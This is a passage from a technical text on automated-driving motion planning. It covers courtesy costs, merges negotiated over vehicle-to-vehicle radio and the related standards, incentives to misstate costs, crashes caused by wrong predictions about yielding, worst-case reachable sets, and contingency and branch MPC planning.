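The same knowledge makes a leader aggressive. A selfish cost function does little harm in a pipeline planner, which can only stay out of other drivers' way. But if the planner predicts that the driver behind will brake to avoid a crash, cutting in adds little to its own cost, because the other driver is the one who slows down. Burger reports that the planner of Sadigh and colleagues cut drivers off and sped up before intersections to go first. In the extreme case, which Burger takes from later work, the leader ignores collisions entirely and leaves the follower to avoid them.

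Burger describes three published remedies, all of which put the neighbour's inconvenience into the subject vehicle's cost. Evestedt and colleagues (2016) charge the planner when it makes other drivers brake hard. Bansal and colleagues (2018) use a selfishness factor to set the balance between the vehicle's costs and everyone else's. Sun and colleagues (2018) add a courtesy term, which measures how much worse off the other driver is than in the best case for that driver. In its simplest form the planner minimises

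$$J_L(\xi,\eta^*)+c\,\big[J_F(\xi,\eta^*)-J_F^{\text{best}}\big].$$

With this term, their simulated car left more space when it merged.

In the arrival-time example, a courtesy weight of $c=1$ raises the leader's contribution from 0.21 to 0.54 seconds and cuts the neighbour's cost from 0.67 to 0.37. The total cost falls from 0.98 to 0.81, but stays above the joint plan's 0.75 because the neighbour still minimises only its own cost.

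A courteous leader counts the neighbour's costs, as joint planning does, but predicts that the neighbour will consider only its own.

Courtesy can't correct a wrong reaction function. If the planner expects a driver to brake and the driver doesn't, even a courteous merge ends in a collision. The planner also has to know what the other driver minds, because the formula underestimates the effect on someone who hates braking. The weight $c$ needs tuning too, like the weights in a joint plan. Burger's method adjusts how strongly the planner considers its impact on others, with results that range from overly aggressive to overly conservative. At a busy on-ramp, almost every merge inconveniences someone, so a planner with a high enough weight will stop at the end of the lane and wait.

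## Cooperative driving by request and agreement

A planner without radio has to infer from a driver's movements whether that driver will make room, and it may be well into a merge before this is clear. A vehicle with V2X can send a request before it starts to merge. If the neighbour agrees, the planner can rely on that agreement instead of a reaction function.

### How an agreement breaks the loop

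Suppose the two vehicles agree that the subject vehicle may use a certain stretch of the neighbour's lane during a certain period, and that the neighbour will stay out of it. Call this combination of places and times $A$. While it is in that lane, the subject vehicle plans inside $A$, and the neighbour plans outside it:

$$\xi=\arg\min_{\xi'\ \text{inside}\ A}J_S(\xi'),\qquad\qquad \eta=\arg\min_{\eta'\ \text{outside}\ A}J_N(\eta').$$

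Neither trajectory appears in the other vehicle's equation, so each vehicle can solve its own problem in a single pass. The vehicles can also agree on an exact motion, such as a rate of braking, which makes $\eta$ a known input to the subject vehicle's plan.

An agreement also settles who goes first when both orders are fixed points, by committing both vehicles to the same one.

A neighbour's motion still depends partly on the vehicle's plan, because the neighbour may accept one request and refuse another. But the planner gets the answer before the vehicle moves towards the gap.

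In the arrival-time example, the vehicles might agree on the joint plan, which works only if both follow it. The neighbour may have no selfish reason to agree, because its cost is 0.44 under the joint plan, compared with 0.23 if the subject vehicle plans as though nobody will help. A neighbour that agrees anyway is cooperative in Düring and Pascheka's sense, since it accepts a small loss to cut the subject vehicle's cost from 0.65 to 0.31.

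### Slowing one car to open a gap

Kerner and colleagues simulated a request of this kind for the right turn from their gap test, in which an automated car tries to join a priority road from a side road without stopping. The priority road has a single lane and carries 1,161 vehicles an hour. The program works as follows:

1. It forecasts the traffic without cooperation and applies the gap test, with minimum headways of 2.0 seconds behind and 0.5 seconds in front. If a gap passes, it doesn't ask anyone for help.
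2. If none passes, it looks for a vehicle on the priority road that could open a gap by slowing down. This is the cooperating vehicle.
3. It calculates a merging time and the acceleration or braking that the subject vehicle needs to arrive then. From the merging time, it calculates how hard the cooperating vehicle has to brake.
4. Both vehicles apply these values for one second. The program then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

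The forecast starts at 148 seconds of simulation time. The subject vehicle can reach the junction no earlier than 154 seconds and would come to a stop there at 159 seconds. On the priority road, vehicle 3 will pass the junction at 153.5 seconds, vehicle 4 at 157.2 and vehicle 5 at 158.8. No gap in this window passes the test.

The gap between vehicles 3 and 4 seems to have failed narrowly. The published figures imply that vehicle 4 started about 96 metres from the junction, so its forecast speed averaged about 37 km/h. If the subject vehicle merged at 154.6 seconds, vehicle 4 would be 2.6 seconds from the junction. A 7-metre car takes about 0.7 seconds to cover its own length at that speed, leaving a headway of about 1.9 seconds.

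The program therefore picks vehicle 4 as the cooperating vehicle. It sets the merging time at 154.6 seconds, and the subject vehicle has to brake at 0.21 m/s² to merge then, just behind vehicle 3. Vehicle 4 has to brake at 0.56 m/s² to leave a headway of 2.4 seconds behind the subject vehicle, slightly more than the minimum.

This calculation has no feedback loop, because vehicle 3's motion doesn't depend on the subject vehicle, the merging time depends on vehicle 3, and vehicle 4's braking depends on the merging time. The program fixes the merging time without considering the burden on vehicle 4, which then has to do whatever braking is still needed. This resembles a leader-follower plan more than a joint plan, except that the follower has agreed to it.

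The values change as new measurements arrive:

| Time of forecast (s) | Merging time (s) | Subject vehicle's braking (m/s²) | Vehicle 4's braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 154.6 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 149 | 154.7 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 150 | 154.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 151 | 155.1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 152 | 154.7 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 153 | 154.7 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 154 | 154.7 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The simulated measurements contained no errors, so these changes probably come from the random variation that the traffic model adds to human driving. With only the request at 148 seconds, vehicle 4 would have braked too gently for the merging time forecast at 151 seconds. The subject vehicle merges at 154.7 seconds without stopping.

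The vehicles behind vehicle 4 also have to slow down, although they received no request. The effect is small, with a lowest speed among vehicles 4 to 8 of 31.3 km/h with cooperation and 33.5 km/h without it.

### How late a request can come

A cooperating vehicle needs time to open a gap. If it brakes at a steady rate $b$ for $T$ seconds, it falls $\tfrac12bT^2$ behind where it would otherwise have been. It is also travelling more slowly by $bT$, so it needs less distance for the same headway $\tau_c$. In total, braking gains

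$$G=\tfrac12bT^2+bT\tau_c.$$

Vehicle 4 brakes at 0.56 m/s² for 6.6 seconds with a headway of 2.4 seconds, which gives 12 metres from falling back and 9 metres from the lower speed.

Kerner and colleagues limit the cooperating vehicle's braking to 1 m/s², so it can't open the gap in time if it is too close to the junction. In the simulation, the minimum distance is 78.5 metres, and vehicle 4 had about 17 metres to spare.

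The formula also shows how late the subject vehicle could have asked. If vehicle 4 had held its speed and then braked at the full 1 m/s², it would have needed about 4.5 seconds to gain the same 21 metres, so the subject vehicle could have made its request about 2 seconds later. Raising the limit to 2 m/s² would allow nearly 2 seconds more, but the neighbour would be less likely to accept.

### When the one useful driver refuses

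If vehicle 4 can't or won't cooperate, the subject vehicle has to merge behind it. By the time vehicle 4 passes the junction at 157.2 seconds, the subject vehicle has slowed to 3.89 km/h. It could then ask vehicle 5 to make room, but vehicle 5 is only 1.6 seconds behind vehicle 4. A car merging from near standstill also needs a much longer gap than one merging at speed. Vehicle 5 and the cars behind it would have to slow down considerably, and the subject vehicle would avoid little more than the last few km/h of braking. Kerner and colleagues doubt that this kind of cooperation is effective enough to use in practice.

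Their simulation assumes that every vehicle can communicate and is willing to help. They expect the possibilities to be very limited if well under 100% of vehicles cooperate, and leave the statistics to later work.

Cooperation is less likely when a manoeuvre needs more vehicles to agree. Suppose 30% of vehicles have the equipment and 80% of those accept a request, so that 24% of all vehicles would cooperate. Assume also that each vehicle's willingness is independent of the others'. A right turn that depends on one particular vehicle then succeeds 24% of the time, and a left turn that needs one particular vehicle in each direction succeeds about 6% of the time. The chances are better when any one of several vehicles could open a usable gap. With five such vehicles, as might happen on a long motorway ramp, the chance that at least one agrees is about 75%.

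The result also comes from a single simulated encounter, in which the same model both generated the traffic and forecast it. Only 1% of the simulated vehicles were automated, so vehicle 4 would most likely have had a human driver. In the simulation, vehicle 4 brakes exactly as the program calculates, with a new value every second. A person could respond to a request to ease off, but probably not to a change from 0.59 to 0.50 m/s². The simulation is good evidence that one vehicle's mild braking can save another from stopping, but much weaker evidence of how often this would work on a real road.

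### Reserving a piece of road

Heß, Lattarulo and colleagues, in *Fast Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, propose a protocol in which vehicles exchange neither trajectories nor braking rates. The subject vehicle asks for temporary use of a moving piece of road. Its request specifies where the piece begins, its length $L$, its speed $v_0$, and the times $t_0$ and $t_1$ between which the reservation applies. With $s$ for position along the lane and $s_0$ for the starting point, the reserved area is

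$$A=\{(s,t):\ t_0\le t\le t_1,\quad 0\le s-s_0-v_0(t-t_0)\le L\}.$$

Each vehicle that receives the request checks whether it can keep out of this area at an acceptable cost. If so, it broadcasts a confirmation with the request's number; otherwise it sends nothing.

A confirmation changes both vehicles' planning problems. The cooperating vehicle adds an imaginary vehicle of length $L$ to the lane, and its planner avoids this vehicle like any other. The subject vehicle's planner normally treats the neighbour as an obstacle moving at constant speed, but during the reservation it removes this obstacle and restricts itself to the reserved area. Both vehicles can then adjust their trajectories without telling each other, as long as they respect the reservation.

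Heß and colleagues tested the protocol with a real automated car and a simulated one, driving side by side at up to 60 km/h towards an obstacle in the real car's lane. The real car requested space in the other lane, the simulated car braked to stay out of it, and the real car changed lanes in front. However, the real car began the lane change too early because its program had removed the simulated car from its list of obstacles altogether, not just for the reserved period. Outside that period, the planner still needs an ordinary forecast of its neighbour's motion. The researchers corrected the mistake and repeated the test with two simulated cars. Both cars' programs ran on the same computer in the real car, so the test gives little evidence of how the protocol would work over a radio link.

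In another simulation, a fast car caught up with one limited to 7 m/s on a winding city road and requested the space ahead of it. The slow car accepted and stopped to keep the space clear. The protocol worked as intended, but the outcome may not have been good. An agreement shows that the neighbour's program accepted a disadvantage to its own car, but it doesn't guarantee that the benefit to the other car was larger.

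The work was part of a German research programme on cooperating vehicles, whose results appear in *Cooperatively Interacting Vehicles*, edited by Stiller, Althoff and colleagues (2024). Besides reservations, the programme studied groups of vehicles that plan in order of priority, and vehicles that calculate which parts of the road each could reach and then negotiate over any overlap.

### Standards and trials

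Vehicles from different manufacturers can make agreements only if they use the same messages. SAE's taxonomy of cooperative driving distinguishes four classes of cooperation:

- **Status-sharing:** a vehicle reports its present state, such as its position and speed.
- **Intent-sharing:** it also reports what it plans to do.
- **Agreement-seeking:** vehicles propose manoeuvres to one another and accept or refuse them.
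- **Prescriptive:** an authorised sender, such as a police car or a roadside unit, directs other vehicles.

Status-sharing gives the planner better starting data but doesn't solve the prediction problem. Intent-sharing solves it when the neighbour's plan doesn't depend on the subject vehicle. In an example from *Rating Cooperative Driving*, by Burger, Orzechowski and colleagues, a car waits to turn left at an intersection while another approaches from the right with the right of way. If the approaching car broadcasts that it will turn right, the waiting driver learns that their paths don't conflict and can go at once.

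When two vehicles' plans depend on each other, broadcasting them recreates the feedback loop over the radio. Each vehicle receives the other's plan, changes its own and broadcasts again, and the exchange can cycle, as other repeated corrections can.

The European standards organisation ETSI is developing a service that lets vehicles seek agreement on manoeuvres. It laid the groundwork in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). Each vehicle regularly broadcasts the trajectory it is currently driving, called its reference trajectory. If a vehicle would prefer a different trajectory but another vehicle is in the way, it can also broadcast a requested trajectory. When trajectories conflict, the vehicle with lower priority under traffic law must change its plan, while the one with higher priority may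 change its own if it finds the change acceptable. Obliging only one vehicle to adapt prevents the two from endlessly adjusting to each other.

In the basic version, a neighbour accepts a request by changing its own reference trajectory. ETSI also describes extensions in which vehicles explicitly accept or decline requests, make counter-proposals, or offer help before receiving a request. Other vehicles can use the broadcast trajectories instead of their own predictions.

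Agreements become harder to reach as they involve more vehicles. In one of ETSI's examples, a car on a three-lane road wants to move into the middle lane to overtake. The car it asks for room can slow down or move to the third lane, and moving may require an agreement with another car. If two cars with equal rights want the same space in the middle lane, the first to announce its plan gets it.

Vehicles may also disagree about whether there is a conflict. A car joining a motorway might accept a time to collision of less than 1 second, while the car already on it requires more.

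The standards are still being developed. In the United States, SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition of a standard for these exchanges. ETSI's study leaves open how far to harmonise its message format with SAE's. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (January 2026) still described the ETSI standard as ongoing.

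They also report a trial on a proving ground. A prototype car was driving itself with a motorway system when a neighbouring car sent a message that it intended to cut in. The prototype slowed to open a gap, and the two cars exchanged further messages to coordinate their timing and trajectories. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu conclude that the cars can negotiate such manoeuvres in real time. The trial goes further than the earlier test with a simulated partner, because the exchange worked within an automated driving system on a real vehicle. But both cars were there to cooperate, so the trial can't be used to estimate how often vehicles in ordinary traffic would agree.

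### Delayed and lost messages

Radio transmission between nearby vehicles takes only a few milliseconds, according to ETSI. The total delay also includes the time each vehicle takes to process its sensor data, decide, and run the communication and security software. The planner of Heß and colleagues updates ten times a second and usually calculates a manoeuvre in about a millisecond. If each vehicle handles a message in its next update, a request and its answer take roughly 0.2 seconds plus the time for sensing and communication.

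In the junction simulation, the request could have been sent about 2 seconds later, which leaves easily enough time for a single exchange between automated vehicles. Several rounds of counter-proposals, or a human driver who has to read a message and decide, could use up all of that time.

A lost message is dangerous if it leaves one vehicle relying on an agreement that the other has no record of. Heß and colleagues largely prevent this by treating silence as refusal. If the request is lost, the neighbour sends no confirmation and the subject vehicle continues to rely on its ordinary forecast. If the confirmation is lost, the neighbour keeps the area clear unnecessarily, which is wasteful but safe. The neighbour cannot tell whether its confirmation arrived, but this doesn't matter because it keeps the area clear either way.

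Suppose each message has a 5% chance of being lost. A request and one confirmation both arrive about 90% of the time, and a request and confirmations from two vehicles about 86% of the time. With one neighbour, just under 5% of exchanges end with the neighbour braking unnecessarily because its confirmation is lost. Repeating the messages helps if the losses are independent, but much less if a lorry between the two vehicles is blocking every message.

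Some failures are harder to notice. ETSI warns that an error in a vehicle's estimate of its own position can place its broadcast trajectory in the wrong lane. The security system also requires vehicles to change their radio identities periodically. If a cooperating vehicle does this during a manoeuvre, the subject vehicle may no longer know which vehicle agreed to cooperate. ETSI suggests letting vehicles keep their identities until the manoeuvre is over.

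### Vehicles without the equipment

For a long time, most agreements will be made in traffic that includes vehicles unable to take part. An agreement settles only the motion of the vehicles that made it, so the planner still has to predict the others. If a cooperating vehicle on a motorway opens a gap for the subject vehicle, an unequipped car in the next lane may move into it first. The subject vehicle then can't merge, even though the cooperating vehicle carried out the agreement.

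In ETSI's overtaking example, the subject vehicle therefore waits to move until its own sensors confirm that the gap has opened. Equipped vehicles can also share their detections of unequipped ones. This helps the planner locate those vehicles, but it doesn't reveal what their drivers intend.

Equipment alone isn't enough either. ETSI notes that vehicles will have different software versions and antenna positions. It also wants messages to show whether a person or a computer is driving, so that the subject vehicle can estimate how accurately its neighbour is likely to carry out the agreement.

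### Can vehicles trust each other's stated costs?

A neighbour can better decide whether to grant a request if it knows how much the other vehicle would benefit. Ulbrich and colleagues give the example of a late bus telling an automated car that waiting would affect it very badly. They also point out that a vehicle can gain by misstating how badly it would be affected, and that such negotiation might not work at all without some way to penalise selfishness.

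Suppose a neighbour loses 4 units by letting another vehicle in. If that vehicle would gain 3 units but reports a gain of 10, the neighbour makes room and the two together are 1 unit worse off. If such false reports become common, neighbours will learn to ignore reported gains, and even a late bus that would really gain 10 units won't be let in.

Burger and colleagues agree that vehicles need a mechanism to guarantee trust, though they don't design one. They suggest a vehicle might make room in exchange for money, travel-time credit or a better reputation.

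Making the merging vehicle pay its neighbour's cost removes its reason to overstate its gain, but gives the neighbour a reason to overstate the cost. If the neighbour's cost is 4 units, a vehicle that would gain only 3 won't ask to merge. But the neighbour can now profit by claiming a cost of 9. A vehicle that would gain 8 then won't ask either, although merging would have left the two of them 4 units better off in total. A fixed price of 5 would give neither side a reason to misstate its gain or cost, but a neighbour with a cost of 6 would refuse even a vehicle that would gain 20.

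Reputation works only if others can recognise a vehicle and detect its false claims. Changing radio identities make recognition difficult, and ETSI's cost measure makes false claims hard to detect. ETSI proposes that vehicles label each trajectory with a cost between −1 and 1, where −1 stands for the best trajectory a vehicle could have if all the others gave way and 1 for the greatest effort it would make to help another vehicle. The scale limits the size of a claim, but there is no standard formula for the values in between, so two manufacturers' cars may give different costs for the same trajectory. A high cost could therefore be a false claim or the result of a different formula. ETSI wants vehicles to detect and report misbehaviour. They can check another vehicle's reported position against their sensor data, but they cannot check its stated cost this way.

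Vehicles can avoid the problem by not exchanging costs. Under the protocol of Heß and colleagues, a neighbour considers only its own cost of granting a reservation, and others can see whether it keeps its promise. However, the neighbour can't tell whether the requesting car is about to run out of ramp or would only save a second. A selfish vehicle could also make constant requests and never grant any. Kerner and colleagues don't use stated costs either, but they limit the cooperating vehicle's braking to 1 m/s², which would restrict how much a selfish vehicle could gain from any one request.

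## When a neighbour does not respond as the plan assumes

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled out into the side of a city bus. The car's software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield.

### A bus that kept going

*Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane of a wide boulevard and was preparing to turn right at a red light. It moved to the right edge of the lane to pass the cars waiting to go straight. According to the project's own account, *Scenes from the streets* (Waymo, 2016), Google had begun teaching its cars to do this only a few weeks earlier.

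Sandbags around a storm drain then blocked the way, and the car stopped. When the light turned green, the traffic beside it started moving. The car let a few vehicles pass and began to angle back towards the centre of the lane. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the car hit the bus. The car was travelling at less than 2 mph (3 km/h) and the bus at about 15 mph (24 km/h). Nobody was injured.

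The car's plan assumed that it would go first because it was ahead of the bus. As Waymo suggests, the bus driver probably assumed that the car would stay put. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but the first belongs to the fixed point "the car goes" and the second to "the bus goes".

The car could easily have avoided the crash. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 2 mph stops within about 13 centimetres. The car hit the side of the bus, so the front of the bus had already gone past, which was good evidence that the bus wasn't yielding. Staying out of the bus's path until it visibly slowed would have delayed the car by a few seconds at most.

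Google accepted some responsibility. It reviewed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed its software so that its cars would expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than other vehicles do. This change improves the forecast, but it doesn't specify what a car should do when a neighbour that usually yields keeps going.

In a more recent crash, by contrast, the neighbour stopped when the software expected it to continue. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between a passenger car and an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi. The fault arises above 40 mph (64 km/h), when another vehicle moves slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into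 its lane, and plan a path that left it unable to respond in time. In Las Vegas, according to Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi slowed down and steered right, while the other car stopped completely and stayed in the shoulder lane. Zoox updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles within nine days.

A third case may fit less closely, because the available documents don't establish that the software expected other cars to make room. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes an investigation into 16 crashes of test vehicles run by the company Avride, some of which had changed lanes directly into a car alongside. It states that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness", but neither it nor the recall that followed mentions such an expectation, so the cause may have been different. According to NHTSA's *Part 573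 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride added constraints that prevent a lane change whenever the software identifies a potential conflict. This remedy restricts what the vehicle may do, whereas Google's published change altered how its cars expect a bus to behave.

### Everything a neighbour could do

Worst-case planning takes such restrictions to their logical end. Instead of predicting one motion, or several with probabilities, the program calculates a set that contains every motion the neighbour could make. If a neighbour is at position $s$ with speed $v$, can brake at up to $b$ and can accelerate at up to $a$, then after $t$ seconds it is somewhere in

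$$\Big[\,s+vt-\tfrac12 b t^2,\ \ s+vt+\tfrac12 a t^2\,\Big],$$

with the lower end fixed once the neighbour could have stopped.

The subject vehicle's plan appears nowhere in this formula. A neighbour may still react to the plan, but its reaction has to be something that it can physically do, so it is already in the set. If $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible motions, then

$$R(\xi)\in\mathcal Y\quad\text{for every plan }\xi.$$

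The planner can therefore calculate $\mathcal Y$ once, before its search, as with a non-interactive prediction. This makes independent prediction valid again, even for a neighbour that reacts strongly. The planner doesn't need the reaction function, but it can't predict which motion will happen.

The set of positions a neighbour could reach grows quickly. For a neighbour at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², it is 5.5 metres long after 1 second and 43 metres long after 3 seconds, not counting the length of the car. With neighbours in several lanes, these sets soon cover the whole road. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) estimates that, in the extreme case, a planner that assumes all other drivers want to run into it will predict a collision every few seconds in dense traffic.

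Researchers therefore leave out motions that break traffic rules. In the example, assuming that the neighbour keeps to a 50 km/h speed limit shortens the set after 3 seconds from 43 to 30 metres. *Safe Cooperation of Automated Vehicles* (Heß, Löper and Hesse, 2017) also assumes that vehicles stay in their lane unless they are indicating or have already begun to leave it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the automated vehicle never causes an accident as long as the others obey the rules.

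That guarantee depends on its rules, some of which are assumptions about how neighbours react. The hardest case is a car coming up from behind in the lane that the subject vehicle is to enter. If that car might never slow down, its set extends along the lane without end, and no lane change in front of it is ever safe. Heß, Löper and Hesse solve this by assuming that its driver notices the lane change and, after a delay, starts braking at a moderate rate. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop. A driver who takes 2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 76 metres. Heß, Löper and Hesse don't settle which values are right, and they point out that no legal guideline specifies how well a human driver must perform.

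The same paper leaves out any vehicle behind the subject vehicle in its lane, since that vehicle's driver is responsible for keeping a distance. On the boulevard in Mountain View, the Google car was ahead of the bus in the same wide lane, so a planner that applied this rule would have ignored the bus. Physical limits alone would have kept the bus in the set, since it only continued at 15 mph.

### Keeping a way out

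The subject vehicle doesn't have to stay clear of the worst-case sets for its whole plan. It is enough if it can always still get out of trouble. Heß, Löper and Hesse add a supervising program between the planner and the controls, which repeats these steps every 0.1 seconds:

1. It takes the next tenth of a second of the trajectory that the planner wants to drive.
2. It searches for an emergency manoeuvre that begins where this piece ends, brings the vehicle to a standstill in a safe place, and avoids every neighbour's worst-case set on the way.
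3. If it finds one in time, the vehicle drives the piece, and the program stores the new emergency manoeuvre.
4. If it doesn't, the vehicle carries out the emergency manoeuvre stored in the previous round.

If the vehicle starts with a safe emergency manoeuvre, it always has one. It drives a new piece of trajectory only after the program has found a safe emergency manoeuvre to follow it, and otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre it already has. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same rule and calls the vehicle's preferred trajectory the "hopeful" plan. The hopeful plan can use any forecast, however optimistic, including constant-speed forecasts or those of a neural network, because the guarantee depends only on the next piece and the emergency manoeuvre.

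*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that planning emergency manoeuvres to be comfortable for passengers makes the vehicle more cautious. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds at 8 m/s² and 4.6 seconds at 3 m/s². In that time, the set of positions the neighbour in the example could reach, without the speed limit, grows to 17 metres in the first case and 84 metres in the second. It therefore makes sense to plan harsh emergency manoeuvres but carry them out only in very rare cases.

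How much this caution limits the vehicle in practice is disputed. Matthias Althoff reported that the safety module of Pek, Manzinger and colleagues caused no loss of driving performance in simulations based on everyday traffic (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2020). This is plausible for traffic that usually leaves room to stop. However, *FloCOS* (2026) proposes a way to learn tighter sets because an overly conservative set can block a passage the vehicle could have used.

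Both can be true, because the drawback depends on the gaps. Suppose the subject vehicle merges at 50 km/h and must be ready to brake at 8 m/s² for the traffic ahead, stopping in 12 metres. The gap behind it must then be at least 34 metres if the following driver needs 46 metres to stop, or 64 metres if that driver needs 76. A steady column of cars with headways of 1.5 seconds offers neither gap, so the vehicle is again stuck at the end of the ramp, like the frozen robot.

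### Safe in every case, best on average

A worst-case set treats a motion that happens once in a million encounters the same as one that happens in half of them. Contingency planning also uses each motion's probability. A contingency plan has one shared beginning, which the vehicle drives while it is unsure what the neighbour will do, and a separate continuation for each possibility.

Suppose the neighbour's motion will be $\eta_k$ with probability $p_k$, and the subject vehicle will know which by time $t_b$. The planner looks for one trajectory $\xi_k$ per case:

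$$\min_{\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K}\ \sum_k p_k\,J(\xi_k,\eta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_1(t)=\dots=\xi_K(t)\ \text{ for } t\le t_b,$$

where each $\xi_k$ must also avoid a collision with $\eta_k$. The common beginning is part of every $\xi_k$, so it has to be safe in every case. After $t_b$, each continuation only has to be safe in its own case, and the probabilities determine how the planner trades comfort in one case against comfort in another.

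Here is an invented example. The subject vehicle is driving at 10 m/s and is 30 metres from a point where its path crosses a neighbour's. The neighbour yields with probability 0.8, and the subject vehicle will be able to tell after 2 seconds. Until then it brakes at a rate $u$. If the neighbour yields, the subject vehicle regains its speed over the next 2 seconds by accelerating at the same rate. If not, it has to stop before the crossing, which requires braking at

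$$b(u)=\frac{(10-2u)^2}{2\,(10+2u)}.$$

Let the cost be the sum of the squares of the two rates, so that harsh braking counts heavily. The expected cost is then $0.8\cdot 2u^2+0.2\,(u^2+b(u)^2)$, which is lowest at about $u=0.7$.

| Plan | Braking for 2 s (m/s²) | Later braking if the neighbour doesn't yield (m/s²) | Cost if it yields | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
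| Best if the neighbour yields | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Best on average | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Best if it doesn't yield | 1.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

All three plans avoid a collision on a dry road. The middle one slows the vehicle slightly, which is a small drawback if the neighbour yields and avoids an emergency stop if it doesn't. This plan still works well when the estimated probability of yielding is fairly inaccurate, because its expected cost is lower than the cautious plan's as long as the neighbour yields more than half the time.

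The safety condition, by contrast, does not depend on the probability that the neighbour yields. If a wet road limited braking to 3 m/s², the vehicle would have to brake at 0.82 m/s² or more from the start, even for a neighbour that yielded 99 times out of 100.

The required braking depends strongly on the time $t_b$. If the vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to recognise what the neighbour is doing, the required braking rises from 3.2 to 4.7 m/s² for the middle plan. For the optimistic plan it rises from 5 to 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver.

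### Waiting to see and edging forward

In this example, the neighbour yields with probability 0.8 whatever the subject vehicle does, so the vehicle only has to wait to find out whether the neighbour yields. The probabilities $p_k$ are fixed, so a non-interactive prediction with several possible futures is enough.

When the vehicle edges forward during the common beginning, it changes the probabilities, so $p_k$ becomes $p_k(\xi)$. Suppose 80% of the drivers in a column would let in a car that edged towards their lane, but none would let in a car that stayed put. If the vehicle waits, all of them hold their speed, and it cannot tell which ones are willing. It has to edge over to find out, so its planner needs a plan-conditioned prediction.

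Edging is also riskier, because the vehicle gives up some of its room before it knows whether the neighbour will yield. It should stay outside the neighbour's path, or be able to get back out of it, until the neighbour has visibly slowed. At 2 mph, a car can get to within little more than a few centimetres of that path and still stop short of it. The Google car was moving slowly enough to test whether its neighbour would yield, but it kept going without any sign that the neighbour was doing so.

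### Branch model predictive control

*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023) combines contingency planning with neighbours that react. In its model, a human driver approaching a merge or a crossing drives in one way until a certain point on the road, then notices the automated car and switches to one of a few others, such as speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down. Within each branch, the human's motion can also depend on the automated car's, because a driver following the automated car adjusts speed and distance to it. The planner optimises all the branches together, using the weighted sum above. It keeps the automated car's motion identical in all of them for a short time after the driver's decision, because no prediction system recognises a new behaviour immediately.

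They first tested the branching alone, on a traffic light that the car can't see properly until it gets close. A robust planner assumed that the light was red. A planner they call contingency MPC planned for green and kept a stopping manoeuvre in reserve, but gave the discomfort of that manoeuvre no weight. Branch MPC gave red and green a weight of 0.5 each. These planners correspond roughly to the last, first and middle rows of the table above, and the results follow the same pattern. Branch MPC had a lower average cost than the robust planner and was just as safe. It did about as well as contingency MPC when red was unlikely, and better when red was likely, because contingency MPC then often had to brake abruptly. Branch MPC kept its weights at 0.5 even when the real probability was quite different, so it doesn't seem to need accurate probabilities to be useful.

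The second comparison isolates the effect of the neighbour's reaction. The automated car is at a junction, about to join a road on which another car is approaching at high speed. It waits and joins behind the other car if its planner assumes that car will hold its speed, but goes first if the planner models the other driver as adapting to a car ahead. Oliveira and colleagues limit how hard the planner can assume the other driver will brake, so that the automated car doesn't pull out and force that driver to brake too hard.

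The limit on expected braking is a sensible way to keep a planner from exploiting its influence, and it is easier to explain than a courtesy weight. But it protects only drivers who react. If a driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, a plan that expects only gentle braking can still end in a crash. The published comparison covers only one planning cycle and uses the predicted reaction, so it shows that the model changes the decision but not how often the decision would be right.

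In the third test, an automated car and a human-driven car approach a crossing where neither has priority. When the probabilities that the human crosses or stops are both fixed at 0.5, the automated car slows down to be ready for either. The researchers then let the automated car's movement change these probabilities, using a formula from a driving-simulator study of thirty experienced drivers. The formula uses how safely a driver could still cross or stop to estimate the chance that the driver will cross. With this formula, the planned speed rises after about 5 seconds to show that the automated car intends to go. The estimated probability that the human stops reaches 0.856, and the planner accepts a harsher manoeuvre if the human crosses instead, which has a probability of 0.144.

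Speeding up lowers the weight of the bad branch from 0.5 to 0.144, so how unpleasant that branch would be counts less than a third as much in the plan. If the formula overestimates how readily people stop, which can happen when conditioning on the plan is overconfident, the car will prepare too little for that branch, even though speeding up has made it more dangerous.

The tree also contains only the behaviours its designer included. At the crossing, its branches cover a human driver who keeps speed or stops, but not one who accelerates to get through first. An emergency manoeuvre checked against a worst-case set would cover this driver too. The two methods work well together because the vehicle can use the branches to choose a plan and the set to check whether it may drive the next part of that plan.

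### When an agreement fails

A neighbour that has agreed by radio to make room can still fail to do so. Its software may crash, its driver may take over, or a third car may get in its way. Treating silence as refusal protects against messages lost before the manoeuvre starts, and three further precautions protect against failures after it starts.

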